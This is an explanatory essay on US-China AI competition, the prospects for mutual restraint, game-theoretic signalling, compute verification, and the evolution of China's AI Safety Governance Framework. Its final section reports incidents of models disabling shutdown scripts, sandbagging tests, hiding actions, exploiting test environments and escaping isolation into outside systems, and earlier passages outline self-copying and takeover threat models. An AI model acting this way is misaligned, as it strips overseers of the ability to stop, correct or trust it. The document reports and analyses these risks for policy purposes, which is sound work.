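# China's AI safety signals and the prospect of mutual restraint with the United States

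## What was the situation in 2025, and who speaks for China on AI?

China and the United States build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both governments see the technology as a source of wealth and military power, and both have warned about its dangers. Since 2023 the Chinese government has published AI safety frameworks, proposed a world AI organisation and joined safety talks. Since 2025 the United States' stated aim has been to win the AI race. Some researchers who worry about catastrophic risk saw China's conduct as a hopeful sign that the two countries might agree on mutual restraint, in which each side limits how fast or how far it develops frontier AI provided the other does too. Others saw the same conduct as diplomacy meant to help China compete.

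### Loss of control, and why a race makes it worse

Much of the fear concerns loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Developers train a model on huge amounts of data and reward the results they like, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test what came out. This training can leave a model with aims slightly different from those its makers intended, and the tests may miss the difference. That is a nuisance in a simple chatbot, but it could be far worse in a system that plans over days, writes software and acts on the internet, because a system pursuing almost any aim will do better if nobody switches it off.

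Researchers disagree about how likely mutual restraint is, but much less about the situation in 2025. The White House, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), called the inner workings of frontier systems "poorly understood" and noted that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. In China, a report released at the state-organised World Internet Conference in November 2025 listed risks to international security "and even human survival", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

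Competition makes this harder to deal with because caution takes time. A developer who holds back a model for three more months of testing bears all the disadvantages of the delay, and if a rival releases an equally risky model in the meantime, the world is no safer. Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, summarized an argument he kept hearing in the United States: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. This argument depends almost entirely on the claim that China won't slow down. Thompson added that the people who rely on that claim often begin by saying they are not China experts.

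The same reasoning appears inside Chinese companies. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, who wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged training, other companies' models would still advance. Liu, who writes the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips, was mourning his own trade, not describing runaway machines. Tsinghua University's security studies centre, Tsinghua CISS, described the same dilemma among states: no major power wants to fall behind, yet no country can manage the gravest risks alone, because they cross borders.

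Whether China and the United States can stop racing to build AI depends on what each government wants. If both would rather hold back together than race, and race only because each expects the other to, good evidence about the other's intentions could change what they do. Such evidence wouldn't help if either government would rather win whatever the other does. This is why people study Chinese statements on AI safety so closely, and American statements deserve the same attention.

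### The American turn of 2025

Vice President JD Vance announced the new American line at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the title of an earlier conference in the series. He argued that power plants and chip factories would win the future, not "hand-wringing about safety". He also said safety rules deserved distrust because the companies asking for them are often already ahead, and regulation would protect their lead. But Wesley Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes his assurance that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

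Vance said bluntly that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and that Washington would block adversaries from acquiring threatening AI capabilities. He spoke of "authoritarian regimes" that steal AI and export subsidised cameras and 5G equipment. Hodges took the Chinese Communist Party to be one of the speech's three targets. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) described the message as putting innovation above regulation and international accords.

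The Action Plan followed five months later, signed by the president's science adviser, his AI adviser and Marco Rubio. It opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race. Its China policy is mostly about denying China technology and influence. The White House wanted to explore location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern", and to extend export controls to the component systems of chip-making machines. It also wanted American diplomats to "counter Chinese influence" in international bodies, and government evaluators to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. None of the seven sections in the chapter on diplomacy and security proposes talks with Beijing.

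The plan contains more about safety than its tone suggests. The White House ordered a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on methods for controlling AI systems. It also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The stated reason for the interpretability work was that the armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. So the administration was concerned about some frontier risks and willing to manage them, but it also wanted to develop AI faster. A government, including China's, can be concerned about risks and willing to manage them without being willing to slow down.

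### Who decides on AI in China

China has no AI ministry. Real power lies with the Communist Party, and about a dozen Party and state bodies share the work, so it can be hard to tell which statements represent China's position. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Channing Lee, 2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology-policy group, gives examples of these mixed signals. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", while Xi Jinping said that AI must stay under human control. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could come to threaten human survival. The report adds that some readers may take this as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

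Two guides to China's bureaucracy came out in mid-2026. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* is by Matt Sheehan, a specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is from the Asia Society. They agree on most of the agencies' mandates, which the table simplifies.

| Body | Work on AI | Main push | Part in frontier risk |
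|---|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning; leads the "AI+" adoption plan; coordinates the ministries | Adoption | Reportedly oversees CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses and standards; co-signs AI regulations | Adoption | Its research institute CAICT tests models |
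| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and long-range strategy | Development | Advises the leadership on where AI is heading |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Binding rules, registration and testing of models | Control | Guides the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state security | Control | Takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |
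| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Talks with other governments and the UN | Diplomacy | Presents China's position abroad |

Members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, rank above them and also split responsibility. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Party commission that oversees the CAC, so the regulator's warnings can reach the top leadership quickly. Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and science. He Lifeng, who ranks one level below the Standing Committee, runs trade talks with Washington and once headed the NDRC. Asia Society thinks Xi split responsibility deliberately to balance his senior colleagues against each other.

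The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important body for interpreting Chinese safety language, but it came to AI late. It played only a marginal role in the 2017 national AI plan, which the science ministry led, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It has since written China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The CAC originally dealt with online content, and its director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of those rules.

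Two organisations under the CAC, the standards committee TC260 and the emergency-response centre CNCERT, issue the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that covers loss of control among many other risks. TC260 has also set up a working group on AI safety that Sheehan expects to become important for frontier risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to stay influential while the government has little appetite for new binding law. The framework could serve that purpose and still reflect its experts' serious concern about the risks. On this evidence, the CAC's binding powers developed around political content, while its work on loss of control is mainly in guidance and standards.

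The NDRC is the CAC's chief counterweight. After ChatGPT showed how far China lagged, the leadership apparently gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy, though it never announced this. The public evidence Sheehan cites is the order of signatures on regulations, where the NDRC has been second since mid-2023. In 2026 the two agencies issued a joint initiative at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

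The balance between the two camps shifts. According to a rule of thumb in the same Carnegie Endowment paper, the Party favours growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. This control is ideological, so stricter censorship of chatbots would not imply restraint in training more powerful ones. As of late 2025, Sheehan and Singer judged that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

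The two guides differ slightly on who handles frontier risk. Sheehan would send American officials to the CAC to discuss testing of frontier models. Asia Society finds no body in China with both the skill to evaluate such models and the authority to act on the results, and it considers the NDRC's interests to lie in data centres and industry. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, isn't such a body either. Sheehan recounts that foreign contacts told China in 2024 that it needed a safety institute even to be considered for a new international network. Agencies competed to control the institute, and the government settled for an association of existing institutions. Several members test models, but the association itself doesn't. Asia Society's account seems to describe the present better, while Sheehan's is a reasonable guess about where the capacity will grow. The United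 States has the same problem, since CAISI has the expertise but can't block a release.

The foreign ministry speaks officially for China, but it cannot on its own commit the CAC, the NDRC or the army to anything. Sheehan sees a general pattern in which the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack power at home, and those with power have little practice or interest in talking to foreigners. A statement by Xi outranks anything from the ministry or the agencies, but a sentence about human control leaves the agencies plenty of room to decide what it requires.

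Public opinion is also a poor guide. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) attributes the lack of public resistance to "control, not consent". Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, cut short a remark about communism in his post because he feared censors would block it.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for what English divides into "safety" and "security". It covers machines that don't injure their operators, networks that keep out intruders, and the security of the political system. A translator has to pick one of the two English words, and the choice can change what a document appears to be about.

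In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in it "a surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. China Media Project (2025), a group that studies the Party's language, disputed this reading in *How China sees AI safety*, comparing the pledge with CAC standards that ten of the signatories had helped to draft. Those standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly. This kind of "AI safety testing" checks a model's answers, not whether it could escape human control. In sample questions marketed as a supplement, support for Uyghur cultural preservation counts as "undermining national unity". When the group asked three approved chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange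 programmes, two gave stock praise for government policy and named no programmes.

The objection doesn't settle what the companies meant by their pledge. A firm can help write censorship standards because the law requires it to, and also worry about dangerous models. But the word *anquan* alone isn't evidence of that worry.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and read a statement about safety as one about censorship. In 2024 a plenum of the Party's Central Committee called for a supervision system for AI *anquan*, which sounds like more censorship if translated as "AI security". But an expert interviewed by China Media Project pointed out that the phrase appeared in a passage on public safety, not content, and took it as one of the strongest signs that the leadership was listening to safety concerns. Names can change in translation too. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before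 development, but its Chinese name, printed in the Carnegie Endowment's paper on the association (2025), translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

The two meanings sometimes overlap. Sheehan and Singer describe the fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's. Because the Party wants nothing in the country beyond its reach, a rogue AI is also a political problem. It may seem a manageable one, though. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) imagines Beijing responding by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining whoever was responsible.

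Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese AI writing in his newsletter ChinAI, writes "safety/security" and leaves the reader to infer which is meant from the context. The listed risks and their accompanying tests are usually the most useful context, though a heading can suggest more testing than was done. Ding notes that a CAICT safety benchmark included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The benchmark's update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only how often models make things up.

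## What would count as a credible sign of willingness to hold back?

A government can warn about loss of control, and make clear which sense of *anquan* it means, while still intending to race. Other governments know this and discount the warning. How much they should discount it depends on what the speaker would gain by racing and on how many governments intending to race would have said the same thing. Political scientists developed most of this reasoning to analyze armies and missiles, and AI researchers later adopted it. It applies to both Beijing and Washington.

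### Two games with different answers

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of Britain, which needed a navy to keep its trade routes open, but a navy big enough for that could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. States often don't see that their own defenses threaten others. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty, so any Soviet objection would look like an admission of guilt.

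Jervis compared two games that rivals in this position might be playing. In both, each government chooses between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will choose. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to one government, and the other's payoffs mirror them.

| Game | Both restrain | Both race | It races alone | It restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
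| Assurance game | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government that expects the other to hold back gets 3 points by holding back too, or 5 by racing. If it expects the other to race, it gets 0 by holding back or 1 by racing. Racing scores higher either way, so both race and end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Good news about the other side's intentions only strengthens the case for racing, because it widens the advantage from 1 point to 2.

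The assurance game is Jervis's "stag hunt", after a story in Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Here a government that races alone gets only 3, less than the 5 from joint restraint, perhaps because its leaders fear what they would be rushing to build. Let *p* be the chance that the other government restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 5*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half, so in this game evidence about the other side can change the decision.

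*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a formula for whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. In the formula, *A* is the value of getting AGI first, *B* is the value of getting it second, *x* is the chance that a cautious country still finishes ahead of a hasty one, and *c* is the harm to both countries if either is hasty. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and in an assurance game if it is smaller. If being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and the cautious country has a one in four chance, the left side is 2. Leaders who put the shared harm at 1 will then race whatever the other country does,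 while leaders who put it at 3 would rather hold back together. Even in the second case, a race is stable once it has begun, because neither side gains by stopping alone.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is an assurance game. It starts from the premises of people who want to race. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army, a rival has reason to attack before the superintelligence is finished, and losing control of it would be as dangerous as losing to the rival. The argument is strong against anyone who accepts those premises, but much less relevant to a government that expects steady commercial and military gains from better AI. The American Action Plan and China's "AI+" plan are both largely about gains of that kind.

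Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad leaders must think loss of control would be before they choose to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about how to win it, both race if leaders think loss of control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If leaders think it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each country pauses even if the other doesn't. Between these thresholds, the outcome depends on trust and signals. When one country is well ahead, the model also allows an outcome in which that country pauses and the other races to overtake it.

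In all of these models, enough shared fear makes restraint possible, but the models don't measure how afraid either government is. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that followed. All the government actions they list came before the United States changed course in 2025.

Governments can also misjudge the game by leaving out an option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would. The argument Thompson kept hearing, that America can't slow down because China won't, similarly treats China's choice as already made.

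### What a signal does to the odds

A government counts as willing here if its payoffs are those of the assurance game, and as unwilling if they are those of the prisoner's dilemma. The figures below are also invented, and only show how the arithmetic works. If 300 of 1,000 governments that look alike from outside are willing, an observer who knows nothing else should put the chance that any one of them is willing at 30%.

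Suppose that 300 of 1,000 governments are willing to hold back. If 90% of the willing governments would make a statement about the dangers of AI, and 60% of the unwilling ones would too because it sounds responsible and commits them to nothing, then 270 willing and 420 unwilling governments would make it. The statement raises the chance that a government is willing from 30% to about 39%, which makes it weak evidence. Such a statement is called cheap talk because insincere speakers can make it as easily as sincere ones. Repeating it adds little, since a government that has said it once can easily say it again.

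If 50% of willing governments would take a more demanding step and only 5% of unwilling ones would, then 150 willing and 35 unwilling governments take it, and the chance that a government taking it is willing rises to about 81%. Economists and political scientists call such a step a costly signal. Not taking the step is weaker evidence, because half of the willing governments don't take it either. The chance that a government is willing drops only to about 18% if it doesn't take the step.

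Even an 81% chance that the other government is willing to hold back may not be enough, because a willing government will still race if it doubts its rival. If willing governments restrained themselves only 60% of the time, and unwilling ones never did, the chance of restraint would be about 49%, just short of the 50% that the assurance game requires. Each government therefore has to send signals as well as read them. Washington's actions affect how much weight a Chinese signal deserves, and Beijing's actions affect American signals in the same way.

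Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by incurring them up front, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. A government would sink costs by holding a finished model back from release, and would tie its hands by promising its voters a limit on training, provided those voters cared. Tying hands looks harder for Chinese leaders, who face no competitive elections and censor criticism. American leaders have the opposite problem, because an election can replace the person who made the promise and, as Jervis noted, decision makers cannot bind their successors.

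States use Fearon's signals to show a rival that they will stand firm, whereas a government that wants mutual restraint has to show that it won't take advantage of its rival. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applied costly signals to that problem and found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. A useful step is therefore risky enough to deter a government that only wants to win, but small enough for a willing government to survive if it has misjudged its rival. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments on Kydd's model, in which signals changed players' behaviour in the directions he predicted. Because the players were not governments with armies, the results support the model's logic more than any particular figure.

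*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives a reason to take words more seriously. In its model of crisis bargaining, even cheap talk can change what states believe about an adversary's intentions, because a threatened state can do more than give in or stand firm. It can also mobilise, for example, or try to weaken the state that threatens it. A threat may therefore provoke a response that harms whoever made it, which is a reason to believe it. This reasoning lends much less credibility to reassurance, because a government that plans to race loses nothing if its assurances persuade a rival to relax.

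### Four tests

The hypothetical statement changed the odds less than the hypothetical step because so many unwilling governments would have made the same statement. Readers can judge a signal by asking what would have stopped an unwilling government from sending it. The answer depends mostly on whether the act requires the government to give something up, whether it is specific, whether it binds the country's own developers, and whether others can check it.

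A signal of restraint is credible only if sending it means giving up some advantage in the AI race. An unwilling government can host an expensive summit and go on building. A promise is also weak evidence if it gives up something the speaker couldn't have done anyway. A developer without the chips for a bigger training run loses little by promising not to start one, and a country in the lead loses little by offering to freeze everyone where they stand.

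Governments that are unwilling to hold back can sign a vague commitment and then claim that whatever they do complies. Almost any research programme is compatible with "AI must stay under human control", for example. A more restrictive rule would be that nobody may start a training run above a stated size until independent testers have approved the previous model. Everybody would know what counted as breaking that rule.

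The strongest evidence that a state is willing to hold back would be a domestic law, with penalties, that restricts its own most advanced AI companies. A voluntary pledge by those companies would be weaker evidence, but still stronger than a speech about what other countries should do. States readily propose limits that fall mainly on others. American export controls on chips cost American chip makers some sales and may slow Chinese developers, but they don't restrain American AI laboratories. A Chinese proposal for global rules would also fail to show restraint if Chinese companies could carry on as before.

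A promise that nobody can check is weak evidence of willingness to hold back, however strict its terms, because an unwilling government can make it and break it in secret. Jervis thought inspection could help when each side is ready to cooperate if the other does. It eases immediate fears and gives warning of trouble, though it can't guarantee that the other side won't change its mind later. He also recommended splitting a large bargain into smaller ones, so that each side risks little at any step and can see what the other did before taking the next. Abraham and colleagues add that the threat of punishment only works if countries can detect cheating.

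Few acts will pass all four tests, but an act that passes two is still a more credible sign than one that passes none. Failing the tests does not show bad faith, since a government may be willing to show restraint but not do so because it sees no sign that the other side is willing.

### What checking would involve

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Most proposals therefore limit the specialised chips that run it, since a very large training run needs a great many of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains how such a limit could work. An agreement would set a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, measured in total operations or operations per second. It would then have to list the types of chip that inspectors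 must track.

Counting chips is routine work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out a procedure for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that administers export controls. Officials or accredited auditors visit a data centre, sometimes unannounced. They read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, compare them with the owner's inventory and the numbers reported to the agency, and report any discrepancies. The agency already requires some approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. This procedure is for tracking restricted American chips, but under mutual restraint Chinese inspectors would need the same access to data centres in the United States.

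A count covers only declared sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run its own verification effort to find the others, using satellites and other remote sensing. Each would promise not to interfere with the other's effort, in language taken from the Cold War treaty on anti-missile systems. The draft also provides for inspections at suspicious sites and protection for whistleblowers. But the incident channel that the two governments agreed to in 2026 is for reporting things that have gone wrong, and would not reveal whether anyone had exceeded a limit.

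Inspectors who know where the chips are still can't tell how they are being used, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes checks that would let chips answer questions but forbid large-scale training. It warns that users, or the models themselves, might disguise forbidden work as permitted work. Inspectors could also review training data, but methods for proving which data went into a model need more research. In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reported measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws while it trains models, serves users or does unrelated work. The measurements include training sessions hidden inside work that the operator had declared as serving. The experiment is useful, but it is still far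 from monitoring a whole data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

Neither country would trust monitoring equipment made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far a schematic design, that would tap the network cables of a group of AI chips and record the traffic in a form both countries could later verify.

Older verification methods are closer to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't watch a site continuously. The same survey cites a judgement that the highest level of assurance, which combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, isn't yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had similarly concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements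 About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist, but that inspectors with enough access can often do without them. This suggests that the main obstacle is getting permission to inspect. Either government could offer the other a trial inspection of one data centre without waiting for new technology, and the offer would involve enough sacrifice to be a fairly credible signal.

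*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, argues that states may refuse to limit themselves at all if they can't trust others to do the same. Katzke and Futerman reply that verification can be far from perfect if joint restraint is valuable enough. The assurance game supports their point. If the value of joint restraint rises from 5 to 9, the chance of compliance by the other side above which restraint is the better choice falls from a half to a quarter. Early warning also helps, because it reduces the harm of being cheated. If the lone restrainer gets 1 instead of 0, with the other payoffs as in the table, the threshold falls from a half to a third.

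Governments have reasons to resist inspection even when they intend to comply. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance but not so much that they learn military secrets. General-purpose AI makes this balance difficult because its military and civilian uses look alike and it is spreading through the economy. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easier to police, since it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or learned to do it with far fewer chips.

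Openness can also make a race more dangerous if it reveals how skilled each side is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that differ in skill and can gain speed by dropping precautions. The team with the highest score for skill minus safety finishes first, and the more precautions it dropped, the likelier a disaster. In one case, two teams each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and dropping every precaution gains as much speed as going from the lowest skill to the highest. If neither team knows how skilled anyone is, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know both skill levels, it rises to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. If their hostility is halved, two teams that know nothing about each other's skill take full precautions.

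The model suggests that inspectors should report whether a country is keeping to the limit and reveal as little as possible about how good its AI systems are. It isn't an argument against inspection, because it doesn't include agreements.

Freely downloadable models make much of this harder. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, lets anyone copy, run and alter it. Nobody can recall the copies, and chip inspectors would have no list of who holds them. Adapting a published model usually takes far less computing power than building one from scratch, so the work could stay below any threshold. Some of that work could run on consumer chips, which *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build even superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

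Publishing a model's weights undermines some limits more than others. A cap on very large training runs could still catch the run that produces the next frontier model, because that run happens in a big data centre before there is anything to download. Limits on how people use a model would mostly fail once its weights were public. Publication does give rivals some information, since anyone can test the model to see what its maker was able to build, but it doesn't show what the maker kept back. A promise to stop publishing weights above a stated level of capability would be unusually easy to check, because other countries could download any model that broke it. It would also be a sacrifice for a country whose companies win users by giving their models away.

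## What does China's AI Safety Governance Framework say about losing control of AI?

Every September since 2024, the standards committee TC260 has published a version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and recommended responses, under the guidance of the CAC. The first version listed loss of control last, as something that might happen one day. By the third version, the framework described models that had refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into real computer systems. The recommended safeguards also grew, but most are tests, monitoring and emergency controls, which a company can adopt while continuing to train more capable models.

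### How the three versions are built

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English copy from a European standards project in China. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), an article in China's official science newspaper, described it as joint work by the government, research organisations and leading companies. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists one of the CAC's technical centres among the drafters.

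All three documents start with principles, then cover risks and remedies. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) sets out general principles and classifies the risks. It then proposes technical measures, followed by governance measures for regulators and industry, and ends with guidelines for developers, service providers and users.

One risk in 1.0, for example, is that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The technical measures against this are to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training and to trace what customers use a system for. The governance measures include special requirements for certain users and the registration of AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a threshold, though the clause doesn't give a figure for it.

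Version 1.0 has two classes of risk. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as opaque algorithms or poisoned training data, and application risks come from its use, such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Version 2.0 added a third class for AI's wider effects on society, including lost jobs. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), also attributes the third class to 2.0, while Geopolitechs mistakenly describes all three as being in 1.0. The third class is called *yansheng* (衍生) in Chinese, which the English contents page of 3.0 translates as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

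The three classes remain in 3.0, but agents and embodied AI now have their own headings among the application risks. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and embodied AI means robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Wen says this is because models have moved from answering questions to performing tasks, so their mistakes now have effects outside the computer.

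| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three, with separate headings for agents and embodied AI |
| Main passages on loss of control | Last item under ethical risks | First item in an appendix on trustworthy AI | Preface, fifth principle, model risks and two boxes, plus an appendix on agents |
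| Main response | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human final say, circuit breakers, risk grading | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response |

### From the last of 26 risks to a governing principle

Version 1.0 of the framework lists 26 risks, the last of which is "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It appears under ethics, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. In a single sentence, the entry describes AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and ends up "attempting to seize control from humans". Western researchers worry about the same danger.

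The framework's proposed response was much weaker than its warning. It listed two technical measures against ethical risks. Developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas should have efficient emergency controls. These controls might help if an AI system misbehaved in a power station, but neither measure was designed to detect or prevent an AI system copying itself or trying to gain power.

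The phrase "loss of control" has several meanings in these documents, so searching for it can be misleading. Elsewhere in version 1.0, it refers to self-driving cars or medical systems that fail because somebody misused or attacked them. Version 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The danger there is that terrorists could learn from AI how to build such weapons, which could happen even if the model follows instructions perfectly.

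Version 2.0 of the framework treats loss of human control over AI more seriously than the first version did. It puts the issue first in a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, which calls for human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. It also recommends circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes wrong, and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote one of the expert explainers of 2.0, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of its most important updates and thought it had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

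Version 2.0 also sets out a way to grade risks by how intelligent an AI system is, what people use it for and how widely. Industry regulators are supposed to adapt the grades to their own fields. Sheehan and Singer found the grading scheme still rather general and "a bit bureaucratic", but a regulator needs something like it to demand more from the developer of a powerful model than from the maker of a shopping assistant.

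### Shutdown, hidden abilities and escape in 3.0

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns about recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), in which AI helps to build better AI and so speeds up its own progress. It says that this acceleration is already visible, and that whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control needs "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕). This is a serious concern for an official document to raise, but the phrase doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

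A more concrete passage on model risks says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may also deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Version 1.0 treated comparable behaviour as a future ethical risk, but version 2.0 lists it as an inherent flaw of models, alongside made-up answers. Version 2.0 keeps the larger outcome, AI escaping human control altogether, as a possible derivative risk.

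A box next to this passage cites industry reports of three kinds of incident. A few models, when ordered to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some also exploited flaws in their test environment to raise their scores, got past its isolation and broke into real outside systems.

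TC260 concluded that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety tests. This weakens the remedies in Framework 2.0. A circuit breaker is of little use if the model can disable it, and a low score for dangerous abilities is poor evidence if the model may be underperforming on purpose. Someone who favours slowing down could use the same facts to argue that developers should wait for better tests, but TC260 did not draw that conclusion in the box.

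The box doesn't name the models or their makers, and it contains no test results from TC260 or any other Chinese body. It therefore shows that the drafters follow the international evidence and take it seriously enough to pass on to Chinese regulators and companies, but not that they have found the same behaviour in Chinese models.

A second box covers cyberattacks that models carry out on their own. In research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken through the limits of the test environment and connected to outside networks. According to the framework, an agent could begin such an attack while pursuing a legitimate task, and a severe case could lead to a large cybersecurity incident without warning.

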